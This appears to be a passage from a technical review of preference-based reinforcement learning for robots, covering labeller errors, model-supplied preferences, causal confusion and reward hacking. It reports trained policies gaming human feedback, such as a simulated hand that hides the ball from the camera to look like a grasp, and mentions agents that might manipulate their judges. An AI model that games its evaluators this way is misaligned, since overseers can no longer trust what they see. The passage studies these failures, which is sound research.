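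The 15 people with the lowest test scores made up 30 per cent of the group, and their models cast 29 to 30 per cent of the winning votes, so these models agreed with the majority almost as often as the others did. Voting therefore probably helps more by averaging out errors that all the models make than by overruling a few careless people.

### Simulated mistakes and real ones

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced the benchmark of simulated labellers that Abdelkareem and colleagues later described. Each labeller differs from a perfect one in one way.

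| Labeller | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Noisy | Chooses by the logistic rule with β = 1 |
| Mistaken | Reverses 10% of its answers |
| Skipping | Gives no answer when neither clip earns enough reward |
| Tying | Calls clips equal when their rewards are close |
| Short-sighted | Gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the next |

The short-sighted labeller gives the last ten steps of a 50-step clip about 65 per cent of the total weight. The noisy labeller picks the worse clip 27 per cent of the time when the rewards differ by 1 point, but only 0.7 per cent of the time when they differ by 5. The mistaken labeller picks the worse clip 10 per cent of the time, regardless of how much the rewards differ.

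Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method on two walking tasks and two arm tasks. Wrong answers did the most damage, and Cao and colleagues later found the same for MRN in button-pressing tests. Skips and ties did little harm. On a four-legged walking task, they even led to better results than a labeller that always picked the clip with more reward, perhaps because forcing a choice between two nearly equal clips teaches the reward model a difference that doesn't matter.

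Real people's errors are less random than these simulated ones. The contractors who labelled Pong for Ibarz and colleagues consistently valued hitting the ball over scoring, and the viewers in the Pref-GUIDE recordings seem to have changed their standards. Collecting more labels can't average out errors like these. People may also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no single reward can reproduce those choices.

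Some information is also invisible to people. *ICPL* left one robot-dog task out of its human trials because viewers couldn't tell from a video whether the dog was following its commands.

### When labellers disagree

A simulated labeller follows one hidden goal, but real people may want opposite things. Suppose three people each try an exoskeleton with short steps and with long steps, and two prefer short steps while one prefers long. A reward model fitted to all three answers gives short steps a two-thirds chance of being preferred, which corresponds to a reward log 2 ≈ 0.69 higher than that of long steps.

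A policy that maximises this reward always takes short steps, so the third person never gets what they want. Now suppose training starts from a policy that takes short and long steps equally often, and includes the penalty for moving away from it, with β = 1. The best policy then takes short steps two-thirds of the time and long steps one-third. This suits nobody, because all three wanted a consistent step length. On average, people get their preferred step 56 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent when the policy always takes short steps.

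The combined label also hides the reason for the uncertainty. Three people who are each 67 per cent sure would produce the same reward as these three, who are certain but disagree. More answers of the same kind can't distinguish the two cases unless the program records who gave each one.

A separate reward model for each person solves this problem but can learn only from that person's few labels. Somebody also has to check that each resulting policy is safe. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out that medical leg exoskeletons in the United States require software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation, which would be a heavy burden for thousands of individual policies. Their method, PREC, sorts users into a fixed number of groups and trains one policy per group.

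PREC users label single clips as good or bad instead of comparing pairs. A network first learns from everyone's recordings to predict how each action changes the situation. This step doesn't use the labels, so mistakes in them can't affect it. Each group of users then gets its own small reward model built on top of this network. The program assigns each user to the group whose reward model best fits their labels, refits the models to the new groups, and repeats.

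For example, a user labels three clips. Group 1's model gives those labels probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, which multiply to 0.50. Group 2's model gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, which multiply to 0.12. If the groups were equally likely beforehand, the user joins group 1. The user's labels still slightly influence group 2's model, which keeps that model from overfitting when the group has few members.

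With few and noisy labels on four simulated robots, PREC's policies scored higher than both a single shared policy and individual ones on all three measures of overall welfare that Kim and colleagues used. But they simulated the users, and real people may not fall into such clear groups. The manufacturer also chooses the number of groups. In the exoskeleton example, adding a second group would give the third person long steps, but a manufacturer that could afford to validate only one policy would again have to follow the majority's preference.

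### How a pretrained model answers a query

If the goal is easy to describe and to see, a pretrained model may be able to answer the queries without any person. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, used vision-language models such as GPT-4V and Gemini for this. Their method works as follows:

1. The program picks two camera images at random from the robot's past experience.
2. The model receives both images and a short description of the goal, such as opening a drawer. It describes how well each image achieves the goal and compares them.
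3. A second prompt includes this analysis and asks for a choice: the first image, the second, or no visible difference.
4. The program discards the pairs with no visible difference, fits a reward model to the rest, and trains the policy with PEBBLE's algorithm.

Only the description of the goal changes between tasks. Wang and colleagues tested the method on seven simulated tasks, including folding a cloth and straightening a rope. It worked substantially better than asking the model to score each image between 0 and 1. The method suits cloth because a hand-written reward would have to track many points on the fabric. However, a single image can show that a drawer is open without showing whether the robot yanked it.

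It isn't settled whether comparisons are the best kind of feedback to ask a model for. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a method that asks for absolute ratings instead, and claims that it makes better use of the model's answers. A model that judges each image without seeing earlier ones also avoids the drift that can occur when a person rates many clips.

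*PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) combines a language model with a vision-language model because they have different weaknesses. The language model receives a list of positions and actions. It can follow the timing of a movement but may infer contacts that never happened. The vision-language model receives a set of key frames, such as those where the robot pauses or changes direction. It can identify where things are but often misses how the movement unfolds.

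PRIMT queries each model several times, varying the order of the two clips, and takes the majority answer. It scores confidence in that answer by averaging the model's stated confidence when it gave that answer with the share of repetitions that agreed. If four of five answers favour clip A with an average stated confidence of 0.9, the result is (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85. When the two models disagree, PRIMT gives more weight to the vision-language model if the clips look very different, and to the language model if they differ more in how unsteady the movement is. If both models have low confidence, it records the pair as undecided.

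Without human labels, PRIMT outperformed single-model methods on two walking tasks and six arm tasks. Asking a model repeatedly reduces random errors and any tendency to favour the first clip, but it can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

In *VLP*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a model specifically to compare robot videos. They built its training pairs automatically, so this step needed no human labels either. They report that the model also gave accurate preferences for tasks and instructions it hadn't seen.

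### Asking a person only about doubtful pairs

A large model can take as long as a person to answer a query. Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, report that Gemini took about 5 seconds per query, roughly the same as a contractor. At that speed, RL-VLM-F's budget of 20,000 queries would take about 28 hours if sent one at a time. Sending them in parallel would save time, but each query would still cost money.

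ROVED gets most of its answers from a much smaller model, which converts images and text into lists of numbers and measures how well they match. It adds up the match scores between the task description and each image in a clip, then picks the clip with the higher total. Each answer takes less than 0.009 seconds, but the answers are unreliable, and robots trained on these scores alone achieved little.

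ROVED therefore checks each answer against its current reward model by calculating −log P, where P is the probability the model assigns to that answer. The result is small for an expected answer and large for a surprising one.

- If the result is below a lower threshold, the program accepts the answer.
- If it is above 6.9, which means that P is less than one in a thousand, the program reverses the answer.
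- If it falls in between, the pair is doubtful and may go to a person or a large model.

After an initial 250 answers from the labeller, the program draws 128 pairs in each round and sends the labeller at most 32 of them. The labeller's answers also improve the small model. Without this improvement, success rose at first and then fell as the robot's behaviour changed.

On most of eight Meta-World tasks, ROVED matched PEBBLE with half as many answers from the labeller. It needed 64 per cent fewer answers for pressing a button, 67 per cent fewer for sweeping an object into a hole and 80 per cent fewer for opening a drawer. When the small model had already adapted to a related task, as few as 2,500 answers were as effective as 25,000. Ghosh and colleagues also used Gemini as the labeller and halved the number of queries. They described an earlier version of the method in *Preference VLM*.

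These are large savings, but 2,500 answers are still hours of work for a person, and the 2026 study didn't include human labellers. Sending the person only doubtful pairs can also miss mistakes, because the reward model learns mostly from the small model's answers and can repeat its errors. When both models make the same mistake, the pair isn't marked as doubtful and the person never sees it. Adding a few randomly chosen pairs in each round would take little extra work and reveal such mistakes.

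*SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead selects pairs that are both informative and easy to distinguish, because vision-language models often give no answer when two clips look alike. It also uses a vision-language model to generate some initial guidance for the robot, before the comparisons take over. Its average success rate was 88.9 per cent, 23.3 percentage points above competing methods. SPEAR also taught a Mobile ALOHA, a two-armed robot on wheels, three tasks entirely on the physical hardware, whereas most of the earlier arm policies had learned in simulation.

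ROVED and SPEAR take opposite approaches to doubtful pairs. A pair that is hard for the small model may be just as hard for a large one, and if so, asking the large model wastes a query. Sending doubtful pairs makes more sense when a person answers and can see something the models can't.

### Language models that judge walking

It is hard to tell from camera images whether a robot is walking at exactly the commanded speed. LAPP (Jian et al., 2025) therefore has a language model compare walking robots from recorded data instead. The method keeps an engineered reward alongside the learned one.

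*MAPL*, the 2026 method by Chen and colleagues, drops the engineered reward. GPT-5-mini reads a shortened record of two simulated runs and judges separately which one follows the commanded speed better, which is more stable, and which is smoother. The program repeats each comparison and takes the majority answer. A network then learns a score for each quality, and the policy's reward depends on a weighted sum of the three scores. Chen and colleagues argue that asking for one overall judgement would force the language model to trade off several qualities at once, including ones it judges badly.

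MAPL performed as well as or better than an expert's hand-written reward on flat ground, hills, stairs and obstacles. The descriptions of speed, stability and smoothness stayed the same on all four terrains, but the researchers still set the weights by hand. They weighted the three qualities in a ratio of 1.5 to 1.0 to 0.1 on flat ground and hills, and raised the smoothness value to 0.25 for stairs and obstacles.

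The researchers measured how closely the robots followed commanded speeds, which a short formula can calculate. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can replace a reward that engineers already know how to write, but it is much weaker evidence that people would like the resulting walk.

### Reward code with a person choosing the result

Language models can also write the reward function. This works best when the function can read exact positions and speeds from the simulator, and much less well for cloth. In *ICPL*, a language model reads the task description and parts of the simulator's code, then writes six reward functions. The computer trains a policy on each, and a person watches videos of the policies and picks the best and worst. The language model then uses these choices and a record of how each part of the reward changed during training to write six new functions.

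The study compared this with 30 reward functions that a language model wrote without any feedback. The table shows the best score across repeated experiments. Higher scores are better. The quadcopter drone's scores are negative, so scores closer to zero are better.

| Task | No feedback | Simulated choices | Real people's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | −0.0410 | −0.0195 | −0.0183 |
| Ant | 9.35 | 12.04 | 11.14 |
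| Humanoid | 8.31 | 9.23 | 8.39 |
| Shadow Hand | 9.48 | 13.23 | 10.74 |
| Allegro Hand | 23.88 | 25.03 | 24.13 |

The average improvement over no feedback was 27.4 per cent with simulated choices and 18.4 per cent with real ones. Much of this comes from the quadcopter, whose score is so close to zero that a tiny change counts as an improvement of more than 50 per cent. Without it, the averages are 21 and 9 per cent. For the humanoid and the Allegro Hand, real choices made a difference of only about 1 per cent.

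Even that comparison may overstate the benefit of human choices, because part of the gain may come from a better language model. The experiments with people used GPT-4o, while those with simulated choices used an older version of GPT-4. On the other hand, the comparison used the hidden score to pick the best of the 30 functions written without feedback. For a task with no such score, someone would have to watch the 30 videos and choose, which is most of the work that ICPL requires.

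The language model's knowledge saves many labels. With 15,000 simulated answers, PEBBLE scored 8.5 on the ant task and 6.2 on the humanoid task, well below what the language model's reward code scored without feedback. People's choices seem most valuable when the code fits the task description but not its intent, as when the humanoid "jumped" by lifting one leg.

### Whose preference a model supplies

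When a pretrained model answers the queries instead of a person, whoever writes the task description sets the goal, and the model's tendencies fill in whatever the description leaves out. If the instruction is to fold a cloth and doesn't mention creases, how much creases matter depends on whether the model tends to favour smooth or quick folds. That tendency comes from its training data and its developer's choices. Everyone who uses the same model and instruction gets the same answer, even someone who would accept creases to have the job done sooner.

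This matters little for opening a drawer, since nearly everyone agrees on what an open drawer looks like, but it matters a great deal for an exoskeleton. The model can't feel the straps, and Tucker and colleagues found two opposite preferences among real wearers.

A high success rate doesn't show how often a model's choices match its user's. Researchers could measure this by having the model and several people compare the same pairs of clips, with some pairs repeated. If two people agree on 75 per cent of the pairs, and the model agrees with each of them just as often, it is about as good a substitute as another person. That may still be too low for a matter of taste, because the user would disagree with one in four of the model's answers.

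## How preference-trained behaviour goes wrong

Even a labeller who wants exactly what the user wants can approve the wrong behaviour. OpenAI's 2017 post *Learning from human preferences* describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The policy learned to put the hand between the ball and the camera, where it only appeared to be holding the ball.

A policy can learn to seem to grasp a ball without any information about the camera or the viewer. Lining the hand up with the ball is probably easier than closing the fingers around it, so clips that look like a grasp come up before any real grasp. People prefer these clips to ones where the hand visibly misses, and training then makes the false grasp more common.

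If a real grasp and a false one look the same on camera, collecting more labels from that camera doesn't help, even if they come from more people. People will judge the two grasps the same way, so a thousand labels will contain no more information about the gap between the hand and the ball than ten. Even if the reward model receives the exact positions of both, it will learn from these labels that the gap doesn't matter.

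A second camera can show a gap between the hand and the ball that isn't visible from the first. If the hand hovers 10 cm in front of the ball along the first camera's line of sight, a camera turned by 30 degrees shows about half of that gap, and one at a right angle shows all of it. A touch sensor in the fingers would also show that the hand isn't touching the ball, although pressing on the table might trigger the sensor too. Letting the clip run until the hand tries to lift the ball would be a more reliable test, but people would have to watch for longer.

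OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth. In its post, it reports that this dealt with the problem but gives no figures. The lines address only one illusion, and another policy may create a different one. Kaufmann and colleagues describe an ongoing debate about whether agents trained on human feedback will learn to exploit errors in people's judgement, or to influence people into giving feedback that is easier to satisfy.

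### Accurate reward models that teach the wrong behaviour

A reward model can go wrong even when every label is correct. Tien, He and colleagues studied this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), using three simulated tasks: reaching a target with a two-jointed arm, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They replaced some of an expert policy's actions with random ones to produce attempts ranging from excellent to very poor. A program then compared every pair among 324 attempts using the task's true reward, producing 52,326 labels.

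The researchers fitted a reward network to these labels, tested it on 1,770 comparisons of new attempts, and trained a policy on it.

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

On the feeding task, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 277 by that reward, while the policy trained on the true reward scored only 124 by the same measure, despite performing much better. The failure came from the reward network, which wrongly scored the first policy's behaviour above success, and not from the algorithm that trained the policies.

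In nearly all the feeding attempts, the spoon approached from in front of the face, so moving it towards the back of the head usually brought it closer to the mouth. The network learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth, and the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. On the reaching task, good attempts happened to involve slightly faster joint movement, so the robot folded its arm and spun.

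The accuracy test did not reveal these errors because its comparisons came from the same kinds of attempts as the training data, and few if any showed a spoon behind someone's head. In another experiment, networks with 99.5 per cent accuracy led to worse policies than those with 98.5 per cent. More labels helped only on some tasks. The success rate for feeding rose from 6 per cent with 780 labels to 60 per cent with 52,326, but the rates for reaching and scratching never exceeded 10 per cent.

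### When two features always occur together

Suppose we describe each feeding clip by two numbers, the mouthfuls the person eats and the trips the spoon makes to the mouth. The spoon is full in every labelled clip, so the two numbers are always equal. The reward is

R = w₁ × mouthfuls + w₂ × trips

A person prefers a clip with one mouthful and one trip to a clip with none of either. The Bradley-Terry model predicts this choice with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁ + w₂)), so the label only provides information about the sum of the weights. Three very different rewards fit it equally well:

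| w₁ | w₂ | Predicted chance of the person's choice | Reward for one full spoon | Reward for three empty spoons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 2 | 6 |

If training starts with both weights at zero, every label changes them by the same amount, so they stay equal. A policy trained on the resulting reward model will hurry back and forth with an empty spoon. Collecting more clips with full spoons can't prevent this, and testing the model on such clips can't reveal it.

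A single comparison between one full spoon and three empty ones can reverse which option the reward model scores higher. Suppose the model has one weight for the number of full spoons and another for the total number of spoons. With both weights at 1, it gives the person's choice of the full spoon a probability of only 0.27. One correction with a step size of 1 changes the weights to 1.73 and −0.46. The full spoon then scores about 1.3 points and the three empty ones about −1.4.

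### Removing the misleading clues

Tien and colleagues tried removing inputs unrelated to the true reward, such as joint speeds. This drastically improved the reaching policy but didn't help with feeding, because the misleading input there was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the network needs. For scratching, they added an input that recorded whether the robot had made a proper scratching movement, and performance rose sharply. However, computing that input requires an engineer to define a proper scratching movement, which is the hardest part of writing the reward.

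Leaving out an important input does even more damage. In a separate feeding experiment, the robot succeeded 97 per cent of the time when the reward network received measurements of the food and 4 per cent when it didn't. Without them, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time without receiving those measurements, so the policy didn't need them but the reward network did.

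Two other remedies failed. The first penalised the policy for straying from the situations in the labelled data, similar to the penalty used for language models. A language model's drift can be calculated from its word probabilities, but here a separate network had to estimate the drift, and the policy learned to exploit that network's errors too. The second remedy was to keep labelling during training. After 50 rounds in which the program compared ten new attempts with each other and with the old ones, success was still poor despite high accuracy.

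The second result conflicts with the Atari experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, in which continued labelling prevented reward hacking. Tien and colleagues call their test preliminary, but it is a good reason to check the behaviour directly rather than assume that fresh labels will correct it.

People can also say why they chose a clip. In the spoon example, if someone gave the reason "because she ate more", the program could change the weight on mouthfuls and leave the other weights alone. Torne and colleagues describe two recent methods that use such language. Hirota and colleagues (2025) place comments and trajectories in a shared numerical space, while Hwang and colleagues (2026) treat the reason for each preference as a direction in such a space. Both methods must first learn how language corresponds to movement, and then produce a single reward.

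In Torne and colleagues' method, people name the qualities they are comparing. In a sample recording of the table-setting task, the resulting rewards rose when the robot put down each plate, the cup and the cutlery. A reward learned from overall preferences jumped near the end, at a point where the robot completed no major step. One recording is weak evidence, but it suggests that naming a quality helps tie the reward to the moments that matter. People may still give a sensible-sounding reason that didn't decide their choice.

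### Training a new policy on a finished reward model

A company might want to reuse a reward model to train next year's robot. Ibarz and colleagues found that, on some Atari games, new agents trained on a frozen reward network did much worse than the original agents. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), McKinney, Krueger and colleagues investigated why by repeating the test on simpler tasks with simulated labels.

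On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, the researchers varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of labelling, without changing the number of labels. Longer training made the original policy better but the new policies worse. With 8 million training steps in total, most of the labelled clips showed good running. With 1 million, the clips ranged from poor to good. The researchers suspect that a reward model trained mostly on good running gives poor guidance to a policy that is just starting to learn, because few of the labelled clips show behaviour like its own.

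A smaller experiment shows how a learned reward can go wrong in unlabelled situations. An agent earned reward for staying in the inner of two connected rooms. The original policies rarely visited the outer room, so the reward network had little data about it and sometimes gave squares there very high scores. Many new policies trained on a single network did much better than the original, but almost as many did much worse and earned almost nothing. When the researchers averaged five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original.

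To see why averaging helps, suppose the inner room is worth 1 point per step and the outer room 0. The outer room has 20 squares, and each network's error on each square is an independent random number with a standard deviation of 1. A single network has a 97 per cent chance of scoring at least one outer square above 1 point. Averaging five networks reduces the standard deviation to 0.45 and the chance to 23 per cent. Real networks trained on the same labels tend to make similar errors, so the benefit will usually be smaller.

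McKinney and colleagues warn that what works in such small experiments may not work at a larger scale. The room experiment is still a reason to keep an ensemble, even where it doesn't improve the choice of questions. But nobody has shown that an ensemble would have prevented the Atari reward models from failing.

More recent work starts from a hand-written reward and uses feedback to correct it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) includes the same retraining test. In a simulated pandemic, new policies trained on the repaired reward did well, and longer training improved them further. In a simulated glucose-monitoring task, performance deteriorated when training ran much longer than it had during the repair. The paper recommends training a new policy for the same number of steps as the repair used. This is a sensible precaution, but it means the repaired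 reward is reliable only for a limited amount of training.

If the first policy is good enough, engineers can avoid the problem by keeping the policy and discarding the reward model.

### Judging results or judging decisions

The Bradley-Terry model in its usual form assumes that people choose the clip with the higher total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where this seems wrong. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, a car that was about to crash escapes with only a scrape. Only the scrape lowers the reward, so the model predicts that people will prefer the first clip.

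Knox and colleagues propose that people prefer the clip with less *regret*, which measures how far its actions fall short of the best ones available. Regret is the sum of the advantages used in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, with the sign reversed. The driver who escapes with a scrape took the best actions available, so that clip has zero regret.

The researchers compared the two assumptions on a simple delivery game. Players gained 50 points for reaching the destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. They also lost 1 or 2 points per move, depending on the road, and coins and roadblocks changed the score slightly. The researchers taught the game to people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, then asked them to compare short clips. Regret predicted their choices better than total reward did, and rewards learned under the regret assumption tended to produce better policies. The game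 has fixed rules and no chance, so people could usually work out the best move. Judging the decisions of a robot with dozens of joints would be harder.

The choice of assumption also affects what can be learned from labels. If every move loses 1 point, a direct route of 5 moves scores −5 and a detour of 20 moves scores −20. Adding 2 points to every move changes these scores to 5 and 20, so an agent would do best to wander forever. Under a model based on total reward, both reward schemes predict the same preferences between clips of equal length, so labels on those clips can't distinguish them. This is harmless when all attempts last equally long, but in the delivery game, which ends at the destination, the total-reward model performed very badly without a special correction. The regret model avoids the ambiguity because the extra points change which moves are best.

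Chance creates a similar difficulty. Suppose an action wins 11 points or loses 10 with equal probability, while doing nothing earns 0. The gamble is worth taking, but it wouldn't be if the win were only 9 points. Even a perfectly consistent person who judges clips by their results will rank a win first, doing nothing second and a loss last in both cases, so their answers can't show whether the gamble is worth taking. Someone who judges the decision instead will prefer the 11-point gamble to doing nothing, even in a clip where it lost.

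*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge decisions but the program treats their answers as judgements of reward. In the ideal case, the learned reward is zero for the best action and negative for every other, and an agent that maximises it still acts well. But if the learned reward for the best action is slightly above zero, the agent benefits from never finishing the task. Such a reward is also unlikely to transfer well to a new environment, such as a different building, because the best action depends on the surroundings.

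### Teaching people to answer as the model assumes

Instead of changing the model to fit people, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change how people answer. They tested three ways of doing this:

- Showing people each clip's total reward or regret brought their answers close to the chosen model. But this requires a known reward, so it can't be used in practice.
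- Training people to judge by one of these measures also worked well on the same task. In a follow-up experiment, they had to apply the training to a new task, and their answers no longer fitted the model. The researchers suspect that people were too tired.
- Changing only the wording of the question had smaller effects, which were significant for some models and settings but not for others.

Rewording the question takes so little effort that it seems worth trying before collecting a large set of labels. Training people to add up rewards on a practice task is harder to justify. They would still have to supply the rewards on the real task, and preference learning is meant for tasks where people can't do that.

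Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite research in which people changed their answers because they believed a system would learn from them, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. Labels can therefore reflect what people think a machine should learn as well as what they like.

### Mistakes concentrated on certain clips

Most tests simulate unreliable labellers by flipping answers at random, but real people are more likely to make mistakes when two clips look alike or an important detail is hard to see. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) simulated several kinds of error that depend on what the clips show. They tested these errors mainly on RIME, a 2024 method for finding wrong labels and correcting or discarding them.

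RIME treats a label as suspicious when it strongly contradicts the reward model. If the model gives clip A a 95 per cent chance of being preferred and the label favours clip B, the loss is 3.0, which stands out. If the model gives clip A a 52 per cent chance, the loss is 0.73 for a wrong label and 0.65 for a correct one, so RIME has almost no way to tell them apart.

The table shows average scores on Half-Cheetah for different kinds and rates of error.

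| Pairs with wrong labels | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| Similar clips | 585 | 568 | 381 | 270 |
| Reward model unsure | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |
| Similar clips and model unsure | 562 | 508 | 295 | 0 |

These are averages of only five runs, and the small differences in the first two columns could be due to chance. The pattern also varied between robots. On a two-legged walking task, errors on pairs the model was unsure about usually did no more harm than random errors. Errors on similar clips were often fairly harmless, probably because such clips earn similar rewards, so a wrong answer adds little error to the model.

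Active querying could make the problem worse, because it often selects pairs for which the reward model's prediction is uncertain. If people find the same pairs hard to judge, their mistakes will be concentrated where RIME is least able to detect them.

In 94 per cent of the conditions tested on Half-Cheetah, RIME was not the best method, even though its competitors had no way of detecting errors. SURF often did worst, perhaps because its pseudo-labels multiplied the errors. RUNE, which also lacks error detection, was the most stable. Li and colleagues leave the design of a better detector to future work.

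They also used vision-language models as labellers. On a pole-balancing task, the smallest model gave the wrong answer 46 per cent of the time, but the agent still learned reasonably well. With the same rate of random errors, the agent failed completely. Most of the model's mistakes were on nearly identical images, so its other answers still showed which way to move. On a robot football task, even the largest model was wrong 30 per cent of the time, and the robot did not learn to score from any model's answers. The error rate alone is therefore not enough to judge whether labels are usable.

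No people took part in these experiments, so the results don't show how often people make each kind of mistake. To find out, researchers would need to check people's answers against something else, such as a second camera or the ball's recorded position. Asking about the same pair twice wouldn't be enough, because someone who misses the hidden ball both times will look consistent.

### Hand-written rewards fail too

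Many of these problems also affect rewards that engineers write. Kaufmann and colleagues mention agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points or exploited errors in a simulator. Hand-written rewards can also fail when reused. A 2023 study by Booth and colleagues, cited by Li and colleagues, found that rewards tuned by trial and error can end up suited to one learning algorithm.

An agent trained on a correct reward can still learn the wrong behaviour. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always on the right during training. Agents can learn to run to the right instead of looking for the coin, because both behaviours earn the reward in the training levels.

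A formula has the advantage that an engineer can read it. Someone who sees a term for the spoon's position along a line, but nothing for which side of the mouth it is on, has a good chance of spotting the mistake. In a neural network, the same mistake is spread over thousands of weights. Tien and colleagues found it by measuring how the predicted reward changed with each input, but only after the robot had misbehaved. On the other hand, a person can reject a clip that shows the spoon behind someone's head without knowing how to repair the formula.

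The experiments on causal confusion, reuse and labelling errors don't show whether learned or hand-written rewards are safer. They compare learned rewards with a "true" reward that is correct by definition, but an engineer starting on a new task would have only a first draft of a hand-written reward, with errors of its own.
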